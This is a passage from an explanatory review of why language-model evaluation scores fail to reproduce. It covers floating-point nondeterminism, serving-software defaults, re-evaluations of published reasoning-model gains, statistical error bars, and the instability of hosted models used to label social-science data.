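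They also cast doubt on the paper's interpretation that the spread between settings largely reflects limited precision. If so, FP32 should have brought the spread close to zero. It did for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes short answers and averaged 11.46% over 16 runs in all six FP32 settings, but the reasoning model's FP32 averages ranged from 53.1% to 56.3%. One possible explanation is that the settings did not use the same random choices. Yuan and colleagues note elsewhere that changing the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is fixed. In that case, the six settings partly drew different samples, and much of the spread is ordinary sampling noise. The size of the spread is compatible with this explanation. If each answer independently had a 54% chance of being correct, averages of 16 runs would vary by 2.3 points and averages of 64 by 1.1, and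 all six figures in the table are smaller.

With FP32, a second laboratory can obtain the same score from one greedy run. Averaging lets it obtain nearly the same score without repeating any run exactly, and reduces the effect of all run-to-run variation, including the intended randomness. The model's greedy FP32 score was 43.3% in every setting, while its sampled average was about 54% in all three formats. Neither figure is a mistake, because greedy decoding and random sampling are different procedures. But a researcher who used the repeatable greedy score to measure the model's ability would have put it about 11 points below its sampled average.

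Both remedies take more computing time. Sixty-four runs take 64 times as long as one, and FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, though the team's LayerCast method partly avoids this increase. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many runs and reporting error bars when researchers have the computing resources, and using FP32 when they can do only one greedy run. Larger tests need fewer repeats. On MATH500, averages of four runs had a standard deviation between settings of about 0.6 points or less for all four models.

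### Newer processors, other software and larger models

The twelve-setting experiment is limited evidence about research in general. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and all runs used one serving program (vLLM). Each greedy score comes from a single run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a setting from variation between runs at the same setting. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models above 70 billion parameters or a wide range of processors. Several teams filled some of these gaps in 2026.

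Cooper and colleagues added the H100, a newer NVIDIA processor, to the A100 and L40S. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, using one processor and a batch size of 32. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test got different text on at least one pair of processor types. When the linear layers (the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work) used FP32 arithmetic, the share was at most 0.51%, though above zero in five of the twelve combinations of model and test. These results confirm that answers diverge on newer hardware, but because Cooper and colleagues compared texts, the results do not show how far the BF16 scores moved.

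The same team found that some differences came from the prompt rather than from rounding. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the model received different prompts on different processors, and up to 37.6% of answers diverged that would otherwise have matched. The team then held the date constant. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this divergence, and an experimenter who expected rounding errors could easily have blamed them.

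The number format can also differ between laboratories. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same processor in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, with settings that made repeated runs in the same format identical. Switching formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 19% of answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, about 250 answers would change on the full set of 1,319 questions. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the score would typically move by about 16 questions, or 1.2 percentage points.

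Scoring can hide such differences. On HumanEval, a programming test, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of that model's answers had the same text in both formats, yet 97.6% of the programs either passed in both or failed in both. A correct program can be written in many ways, and a program that fails in both formats also counts as agreement.

The largest gaps in the 2026 work come from software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in six serving programs, using greedy decoding, FP16 parameters and one request at a time on an H100. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. On an L40, the widest gap between programs was slightly larger, at 17.2 points.

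Pape and colleagues then looked for the causes. By default, Ollama penalises repeated tokens, which hurts a model that has to restate numbers as it works through a problem. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also adds an extra marker to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Both are hidden differences in what the software does and would have remained even if the arithmetic had repeated exactly, so they fail the counterfactual test. A laboratory that knew only that it had scored 62% where a paper reported 78% could not know this.

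Numerical differences remained after the researchers aligned these defaults, but they were smaller and followed no consistent direction. Switching off prefix caching in Ollama raised the same model's score by 3.5 points on GPQA, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, but in another program it lowered the score by half a point. One effect involved thread timing, which plays little part in an ordinary forward pass. When two tokens have exactly equal scores, the program LMDeploy takes whichever one its parallel search returns, while the reference program always takes the one with the lower vocabulary number. Making LMDeploy follow the same rule changed the model's GPQA score by 3.5 points.

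The two 30-billion-parameter models in this study were no more stable on hard questions. Across the six programs, Qwen3 30B's GPQA scores differed by up to 5.3 points, about ten questions, while its GSM8K scores differed by less than 0.1. Pape and colleagues traced causes only in the three smaller models, so it is unknown how much of the 5.3 points comes from rounding. In 19 of 20 combinations of program and test, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference program. The exception involved two models only 2.5 points apart on GPQA.

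None of these studies repeats the twelve-setting design on a model above 30 billion parameters. Thinking Machines found 80 different texts from a model of 235 billion parameters but did not score them. Fu and colleagues found similar shifts in small and mid-sized models, which gives some reason to expect the same in larger ones. But all their runs used a single processor, and they warn that splitting a model across several, as is usually necessary for very large models, may add further variation.

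To repeat a published score, a laboratory needs to know which of these settings the original run used, but papers often omit them. Pape and colleagues used a language model to identify 9,018 papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran open-weight models locally, and checked samples by hand. Of the 2,257 papers without code, 36% named the serving program. Another 6,098 linked to a GitHub repository, and 3,860 of those repositories listed their software dependencies. Even a complete list of software may omit the batch size and the number of processors, the two settings that separated 11 problems from 16.

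## Published gains in reasoning models, re-evaluated

The twelve-setting experiment showed that the effect of a hardware change can be mistaken for an improvement in the model, but it did not test any published claim of progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, along with smaller models trained to imitate it. Other teams trained these and similar small models further and reported higher scores on mathematics tests. That April, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) re-evaluated 23 such models under one set of conditions.

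Seventeen of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other six were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. All had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each model on six sets of mathematics problems, including AIME'24, MATH500, AIME'25 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems from an easier competition). They used ten seeds for the two AIME sets and AMC'23, and three seeds for the others. They sampled tokens at random, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and used one type of processor and one software stack throughout.

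### Which gains survived

The table shows AIME'24 results for five of the nine models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The published scores come from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025), which introduced the three Open-RS models. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, which scored 28.8% in the published figures and 28.7% in the re-evaluation. The 95% intervals are based on the spread over ten seeds, so they reflect only random variation in the models' answers to these 30 problems.

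| Model | Published score | Published gain | Re-evaluated score | Re-evaluated gain (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 28.9 | 0.2 (−4.9 to 5.3) |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 2.6 (−3.4 to 8.6) |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 29.7 | 1.0 (−3.4 to 5.4) |
| STILL-3 | 32.5 | 3.7 | 34.7 | 6.0 (1.1 to 10.9) |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 14.3 | 37.0 | 8.3 (2.9 to 13.7) |

The largest published gain almost disappeared, and DeepScaleR kept a little over half of its gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only one of the nine to improve robustly across tests. The interval for STILL-3 also excludes zero, but only narrowly, and its scores on AIME'25 and AMC'23 were within two points of the starting model's.

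The Open-RS claims failed for different reasons on AIME'24 and AMC'23. On AIME'24, the published score of the starting model was right, but the new model's score fell by 17 points when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran it. On AMC'23, Dang and Ngo reported 80.0% for Open-RS2 against 62.9% for the starting model, a gain of 17.1 points. The re-evaluation gave 73.0% and 71.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. About half of the published gain came from a baseline that was 8.6 points too low, which Dang and Ngo had copied from earlier papers.

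The 46.7% looks like the score of a single run. It equals 14 correct answers out of 30, and all six published Open-RS scores on AIME'24 and AMC'23 correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. Averages of many runs would rarely produce that pattern. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original evaluation as using 32 runs. Scores from single runs vary widely. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the starting model 64 times on AIME'24 and got scores from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

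A score of 46.7% would still be nearly three standard deviations above Open-RS3's re-evaluated average, so one lucky run does not fully explain it. However, Dang and Ngo tested three models on five benchmarks, which gave them several chances to get a high score by luck. They also tracked AMC'23 and MATH500 scores during training and kept versions from the first 50 to 100 steps, when those scores peaked. Differences in prompts or sampling settings may account for the rest of the gap.

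Other claims held up better. Supervised fine-tuning raised one 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker, from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also helped models with little training beyond predicting text. For example, Oat-Zero raised one such model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, though its original developers' instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

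Hochlehnert and colleagues also suspect that some training methods overfit to AIME'24. Their clearest case is LIMR, which gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. The evidence for FastCuRL is much weaker, since its gain shrank only from 7.6 points to 4.7, which could easily be due to chance. Making inference deterministic would not remove this kind of overfitting.

### What moved the scores, ranked

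Before re-evaluating the claims, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine of the models, changing one condition at a time. Zhu and colleagues tested further conditions on DeepSeek's small models. The table ranks the conditions by the largest shift either team reported. The top-p setting limits random sampling to the most probable tokens.

| What changed | Largest shift, in points | How the team measured it |
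|---|---|---|
| Seed | about 15 | single runs, AIME'24 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | about 15 | averages over seeds, three tests |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | about 8 | averages over seeds, three tests |
| Computing cluster | 8 | averages over seeds, AIME'24 |
| Order of answer options | more than 5 | averages of 64 runs, GPQA |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 | averages of 3 runs, AIME'24 |
| Version of the question file | 3.9 | averages of 64 runs, AIME |
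| Instruction before or after the question | under 2 | averages of 64 runs, AIME |
| One processor or two | under 2 | averages of 64 runs |

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviations they report for AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 7, and none exceeds 8.9. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.

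Two more conditions affect scores, though there is no single figure for the size of either effect. Models that expect a chat template (the standard markers around a user's message) scored lower without it, and short output limits cut off answers before the model finished its reasoning. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, the output limit in published evaluations ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the number of runs behind a score from 1 to 64.

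Averaging many runs changes the ranking because it nearly eliminates the effect of the seed, the largest in the table. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the average of 64 runs has one of less than 0.8. Averaging does not reduce the effects of temperature, prompts or output limits, because those shift every run in the same direction.

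The order of answer options can push scores in this way. Some evaluation programs always list the correct answer to a GPQA question first, which raises models' scores. With this arrangement, Zhu and colleagues measured scores 2 to 7 points above DeepSeek's published scores for the same four models. A team that tested its new model this way and used DeepSeek's published score as the baseline would report a gain even if its model were only as good as the baseline.

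### Whether hardware could have made or erased a gain

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same evaluation on five computing clusters with different processors and memory. On AIME'24, the average score of an Open-RS model varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by up to 6. An 8-point shift is as large as DeepScaleR's re-evaluated gain and larger than the other four gains in the table. A team that tested its old and new models on different clusters could therefore have missed a real gain of that size or reported a false one, depending on which model ran on the better cluster. Hardware differences alone could not have produced the published gains of 14 to 18 points.

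Part of the 8-point difference is probably ordinary sampling luck. Even if hardware had no effect on the model's average score, five ten-run averages, each with a standard error of 1.9, would typically differ by about 4.4 points between the highest and lowest. The 8 points is also the largest difference found for any of several models. Zhu and colleagues found smaller effects with more runs. Splitting a model across two processors changed its average over 64 runs by less than 2 points, and rerunning an identical configuration changed it by up to 1.4. Rounding errors seem to alter individual answers without consistently raising or lowering the score, so averaging many runs shrinks their effect, as Yuan and colleagues also found.

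Laboratories can use different software, which can change scores in ways that averaging doesn't remove. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters through five serving tools on one graphics card. They attribute roughly 39% of the variation in scores under default settings to the choice of tool, and the rest to sampling and the tools' default parameters. Much of that 39% has causes other than rounding, such as how a tool handles prompts. With greedy decoding, one tool that handled prompts differently changed a Llama model's scores by 4.9 points on average, even though it used the same engine and parameters. Another tool, with its own kernels, changed them by 0.1 points. The same kernels changed a Qwen model's scores by 2.5 points, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to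 the order in which numbers are added.

Exact arithmetic would not have prevented the problem with the Open-RS3 claim. It would have let anyone with the original code, settings and seed obtain 46.7% again, making the claim look sounder than it was. Hochlehnert and colleagues exposed the problem by changing the seed and averaging the results.

### Baselines that were too low

A new method can look better than it is when the old one is evaluated poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported scores for the untrained model well below those from standard evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation. The researchers suspect that unsuitable prompts, programs that failed to recognise correct answers, and low output limits reduced the untrained models'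 reported scores.

One of these papers reported that rewarding a model at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points. A reader of the forum version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak and colleagues replied that, to their knowledge, none of the papers had released the trained models, so nobody could check. The objection is sound, so the higher baseline does not refute the reported gain, though the gain remains unproven.

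A bug can weaken a baseline in the same way. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines five methods that combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a single stage. All five had reportedly beaten the usual practice of doing one after the other. The paper reports that a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training library, silently discarded part of the data during fine-tuning. Fixing the bug recovered most of the gap, and the two-stage method then beat all five on tests similar to the training problems. The bug discards the same data however the processor rounds, so repeatable arithmetic would have reproduced the wrong conclusion.

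### What a fair comparison needs

Two models being compared should answer the same questions, because some sets of questions are easier than others. Each model should answer every question several times, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. Researchers should also report a confidence interval for the difference between the models, since two separate error bars do not show how uncertain that difference is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends computing this interval from the differences on individual questions.

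Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 66. If they took different sets of questions, the gap of 6 points has a standard error of 6.8, and its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 19. If they took the same questions, only the disagreements count. Say the new model alone is right on 9 questions and the old one alone on 3. The standard error in points is then

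√(9 + 3 − 6²/100) ≈ 3.4,

and the interval runs from about −1 to 13. Now suppose the researchers run both models ten times and the average gap is still 6. If three quarters of the variance came from luck in individual answers, the standard error falls to 1.9 and the interval to between 2 and 10. Only the last version supports a claim of improvement.

Measurements on real tests give similar reductions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. The gap between them must be 11 points to reach the usual threshold of significance if the comparison ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs cuts this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions,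 which is why repeated runs help so much.

Such an interval leaves out the effects of prompts and settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this variation does not shrink as a test gets longer. The evaluator has to hold those conditions equal or test several of them. Long rankings also need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a few differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) applied such a correction to a public comparison of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

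### Later claims

Several 2026 papers on reinforcement learning report their uncertainty more openly. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), a new method beats its starting model by 3.3 points on AIME'24, but the standard deviations between rounds of evaluation are 6.4 and 8.0, and the paper does not claim significance for individual tests. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports a significant average gain across tests, but on AIME'24 and AMC'23 the spread between seeds is as large as the gain. Small gains are harder to confirm when training also varies, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that confirming a 2-point improvement takes about a hundred training runs for each method.

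Some gains are far larger than the noise, which counts against any general conclusion that reinforcement learning does not work. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-4B scored between 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated evaluations on 120 AIME problems from four years. After reinforcement learning, it scored between 20.4% and 23.3% in six evaluations on AIME'25. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares two versions of reinforcement learning over three training seeds, and the newer version had the higher average in every comparison. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the newer version raised the AIME'24 average from 8.9% to 15.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points for each version. On AIME'25, the same model averaged 4.4% and 6.7%, a difference of less than one problem, and the ranges overlapped.

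## Studies that use hosted language models to produce data

Many researchers in economics, political science and medicine have a language model label thousands of texts, for example as positive or negative in tone, and then analyse the labels as they would analyse the work of human coders. They often use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and which they can reach only by sending requests. If the model labels the same texts differently next month, the dataset changes, and the paper's conclusion may change too.

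### Ten identical runs at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how often hosted models repeat their answers. In February 2025 they gave eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 to 282 questions each, to five models from 2023 and 2024. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and ran each task ten times with example questions in the prompt and ten times without. On some tasks the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 points above the worst.

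They also counted how often all ten runs agreed. Their stricter measure, TARr@10, is the share of questions for which the ten responses match character for character. TARa@10 is the share for which the ten responses give the same answer, however the model words it. Neither depends on whether the answer is correct. Some of the results with example questions in the prompt, in percent, were:

| Model and task | Best-case accuracy | Median accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Same answer ten times (TARa@10) | Same text ten times (TARr@10) |
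|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 88 | 69 | 44 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 39 | 38 | 34 | 89 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, college mathematics | 50 | 22.5 | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 75 | 31.5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The abstract reports a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst possible performance. The best case counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst case counts it only if all ten did. Readers can easily mistake this for a gap between two runs, but no run of Mixtral scored its best-case 75% or its worst-case 3%.

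A simple model puts both headline figures in proportion. Suppose a model had an independent 31.5% chance of getting each question right on each run. Over ten runs, its best-case accuracy would be

1 − (1 − 0.315)¹⁰ ≈ 98%,

and its worst-case accuracy would be almost zero. Yet on a 100-question test its actual scores would have a standard deviation of only 4.6 points, and the best of ten runs would typically beat the worst by about 14. That is close to the widest spread between runs that Atil and colleagues saw. The 15-point figure is the one that bears on published scores, and on tests this short it is about what fresh guessing would produce.

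Part of the variation may come from the scoring. A program with many hard-coded rules extracted the answers from the models' text, so a rewording could count as a different answer.

To find the source of the instability, Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processor, without the optimisations that companies use to serve many customers quickly. Its output was identical each time, whereas the hosted version of the same model had given a consistent answer to only 22 of the 100 college mathematics questions. The model's parameters were therefore not the cause, but the researchers could only speculate about what was. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), reports that insiders pointed to servers mixing different customers' data, which fits the batch-size explanation that Thinking Machines later tested.

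A language model's total score on a test can stay nearly the same across runs while its individual answers change. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Llama-3-8B ten times on a general-knowledge test, deliberately using random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of the total score was 0.4 points, but only 62% of the questions got the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs. The total score is therefore stable enough to be reassuring for a benchmark, but more than a third of the answers are unreliable for a researcher who wants to use them individually as data.

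### Newer models

Results varied widely in 2026 tests of current models. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) repeatedly sent the same 70 prompts to several models, asking them to label documents and quote the evidence for each label. The counts below show how many of the 70 prompts had at least one run that differed.

| Model | Where it ran | Label differed | Quotations differed | Any text differed |
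|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | the researchers' machines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's Gemini service | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon's Bedrock service | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's own service | 4 | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's own service | 11 | 37 | 70 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much more consistent output on one company's servers than on another's. Quotations varied more often than labels, which matters because an expert or auditor reads the quoted evidence as well as the label. Even where no labels changed across the 70 prompts, the true share of unstable labels could still be as high as 4.2%, or 420 documents in a study of 10,000.

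Some newer hosted models no longer let users switch off random sampling, a complication that did not affect Atil and colleagues. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, reports that Amazon's service rejects the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature either. Deliberate sampling may therefore account for some of the changes in the Claude Opus 5.5 row.

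*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the programming assignments of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, gave 15 students the same total every time, and the totals of the other 8 varied by no more than one point. GPT-5, at its minimum temperature of 1, gave only 3 students the same total every time, and totals varied by up to five points. The two models differ in more than temperature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

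By contrast, Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, concluded that nondeterminism did not significantly affect the effectiveness of GPT-5, which belongs to the same model family. They asked it three times to write 258 test cases for software specifications, and it produced 247, 251 and 246 valid tests, about 96% each time. Removing the examples from the prompt had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate to 46%.

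The two findings are compatible. If each test had an independent 96% chance of being valid, the count would vary by about three tests from run to run, which is roughly what happened. The total held steady because GPT-5 nearly always succeeded and because many different tests count as valid, whereas a grader has to return the same number each time.

The ranking of models can also stay the same when a study is rerun. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and ran everything three times. On one of the main measures, Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5, but seven models, including these two, finished in the same order every time. In Gundersen and colleagues' terms, the ranking was analysis reproducible although the outcomes were not.

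Some hosted models give nearly the same results when rerun on tasks with short answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to five models built to pick the better of two responses. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them, though most of the models' stated probabilities shifted slightly. These shifts would hardly affect a study that uses only the choices, but a study that keeps only choices above a certain probability would sometimes keep different ones on a rerun.

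In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), temperature affected the repeatability of annotations less than is often assumed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated its annotations perfectly at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro, agreement between runs stayed at about 0.77 to 0.80 from temperature 0 to 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

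### From labels to regression results

Social scientists usually put labels into a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one variable moves with another, and publish the coefficients. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the classifications affects regressions that use them. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as "draws from a distribution rather than as fixed measurements".

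The largest measurement of how much labels vary between runs comes from political science. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, at temperature zero. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. When the researchers ran the models on their own hardware, the labels never changed.

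The 26% figure may make the labels look less consistent than they are, because a single different label in 100 repeats is enough to exclude a sentence. If every label had the same independent 1.3% chance of differing from the sentence's usual one, only about 26% of sentences would get the same label all 100 times. The differences probably cluster on ambiguous sentences, in which case the average rate could be much higher than 1.3%. A typical study labels each text once, so the average rate matters more to its results than the share of sentences whose label never changed.

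Random changes of this kind have a limited effect on a regression. Suppose a model labels 2,000 filings as positive or negative, half of them from firms that later cut their dividends, and about 40% of the labels are positive. If 5% of the labels change between two runs, equally often in each direction, the estimated difference in the share of positive labels between the two groups typically moves by about 1 percentage point. The standard error from having only 2,000 filings is 2.2 points. A second run would not overturn a clear result, but it might cause a borderline one to gain or lose statistical significance.

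Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion for finance and accounting. Their simulations showed that statistical inferences held up well despite inconsistent labels, and combining three to five runs made the labels much more consistent. They also considered "G-hacking", their name for running a model several times and reporting only the favourable result, and judged the risk relatively low for such tasks.

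Small labelling changes tend to cancel out, but the effects of nondeterminism may not when the model also does the analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that a language model given the same prompt to analyse data can produce different outcomes. An analysis depends on a few large decisions, such as which observations to drop, and a change in one of them can alter every estimate.

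Errors that repeat on every run can do more harm than errors that vary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that if the gap between a model's label and the true value is correlated with a variable in the regression, the coefficients will be wrong however small the average gap is, and collecting more texts will not help.

In the filings example, suppose 40% of the filings in each group are truly positive, but firms about to cut their dividends write more cheerfully, and the model wrongly marks a tenth of their filings as positive. If it makes no other mistakes, it is 95% accurate. The regression will still report a 10-point difference between the groups, more than four standard errors from zero, when there is no real difference. If the model's arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, every rerun would produce the same false difference.

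### Which of the causes are arithmetic

Coqueret and colleagues name four reasons why the same request can return different output, and only one of them is purely a matter of rounding.

| Cause | What differs between two runs | Would exact arithmetic remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | the random numbers that pick each token | No, unless the seed is also the same |
| Silent model update | the model behind an unchanged name | No |
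| Numerical rounding | the order in which the processor adds numbers | Yes |
| Expert routing | the part of the model that handles a token | Only in some systems |

The condition on the first row matters when a provider lets users choose a seed. Even with the same seed, rounding differences can shift the tokens' probabilities so that the same random number selects a different token. Sampled output is therefore guaranteed to repeat only if both the seed and the arithmetic are the same. If the provider doesn't offer a seed, sampled output can vary even when the arithmetic repeats exactly.

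Silent updates happen when a company changes a model but keeps its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that the same GPT-4 model's accuracy changed over time on tasks such as recognising prime numbers. If a paper says only "we used GPT-4", it may therefore be referring to any of several versions of the model.

Text that software inserts ahead of the user's request can have the same effect without any change to the model, as the date did in Cooper and colleagues' tests. Exact arithmetic does not help there either. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the date affects test results, and that the model's output was identical across runs with the date held constant. The paper suggests "practical non-determinism" as a better name for variation that outsiders cannot control.

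Many large models are mixtures of experts, which means that some of their layers consist of many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. This saves time because each token passes through only a small part of the model.

Some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. If other customers' tokens fill a token's preferred expert, the system skips that step for the token or sends it to another expert. The answer can then depend on the other customers' tokens even if every sum is exact, so this variation fails the counterfactual test. In systems without a limit, routing changes only when rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal router scores, which exact arithmetic would prevent.

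Of the five models Atil and colleagues tested, the mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral-8x7B, had the lowest answer agreement on seven of the eight tasks when the prompt included examples, but on only three without them. This is at most a hint that routing affects agreement, because the experiment did not vary routing and the models differed in many other ways.

A researcher without access to a company's servers usually cannot tell these causes apart, but the experiment by Higton and colleagues partly separates them. For five of their eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosting companies, where rounding is a plausible cause. For the other three, at least half came from differences between companies. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* that an open-weight model hosted by a company is a distinct product, whose model version and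 request handling vary between companies and over time. If one company serves a compressed version of a model and another serves the full one, their outputs would still differ even if exact arithmetic made each company's outputs consistent.

### When a provider withdraws a model

Companies also retire old models. A request to a retired model returns an error or an answer from a successor, even for the original authors. Exact arithmetic would not help here because the original model is no longer available.

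If the authors published the labels, other researchers can rerun the regression and confirm the coefficients. They cannot confirm that the model produced those labels from the stated prompt, or that the authors did not run it five times and keep the best set. If the authors published only the coefficients, other researchers cannot check the regression either.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a textbook chapter, defines its terms differently from Gundersen. A study is replicable if the same model on the same data gives similar findings, reproducible if the same model does so on new data, and robust if a different model does so on the same data. Once a hosted model is withdrawn, only robustness can be checked. If that check failed, it would be unclear whether the original model or the new one was wrong, because the choice of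 model alone can change the regression coefficients.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, prepares for possible changes in its hosted models by publishing its saved measurements as the reference for reproducing its numbers. Other researchers can regenerate every table from these measurements without calling a model. The paper publishes its code and protocol separately as the reference for repeating the study on new models.

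Open-weight models are easier to keep, though keeping them takes some effort. Vilhuber's slides *Reproducibility in an AI World* advise researchers to preserve both the model they adapted and the data it generated. They also note that Hugging Face, where many researchers download models, has no preservation policy, so a link to a model there doesn't guarantee that it will still be available when someone tries to repeat the study.

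### What authors should report

Because results from a company's hosted model generally cannot be reproduced exactly, Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard instead. It covers both the article and the replication package, the code and data that economists submit with a paper, and comes with guidance for authors and for the data editors who check the packages. If a model's outputs are draws from a distribution, one set of labels is a single sample, and readers need to know how much another would differ.

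The textbook chapter therefore counts a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, whether or not any single output matches. This criterion is sensible, but it works only if the original team ran the model several times and reported the spread. A second team that has one published coefficient and one of its own cannot compare distributions.

Higton and colleagues recommend recording the fullest available metadata and the raw responses. *Strangers to Themselves* lists the exact provider and model name, the reasoning settings and the dates of the queries. If the provider silently updates the model, the dates let a later reader work out which version was probably answering. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist that addresses the same need. MCML points out that a model's version, size, runtime environment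 and system instructions can all change its behaviour.

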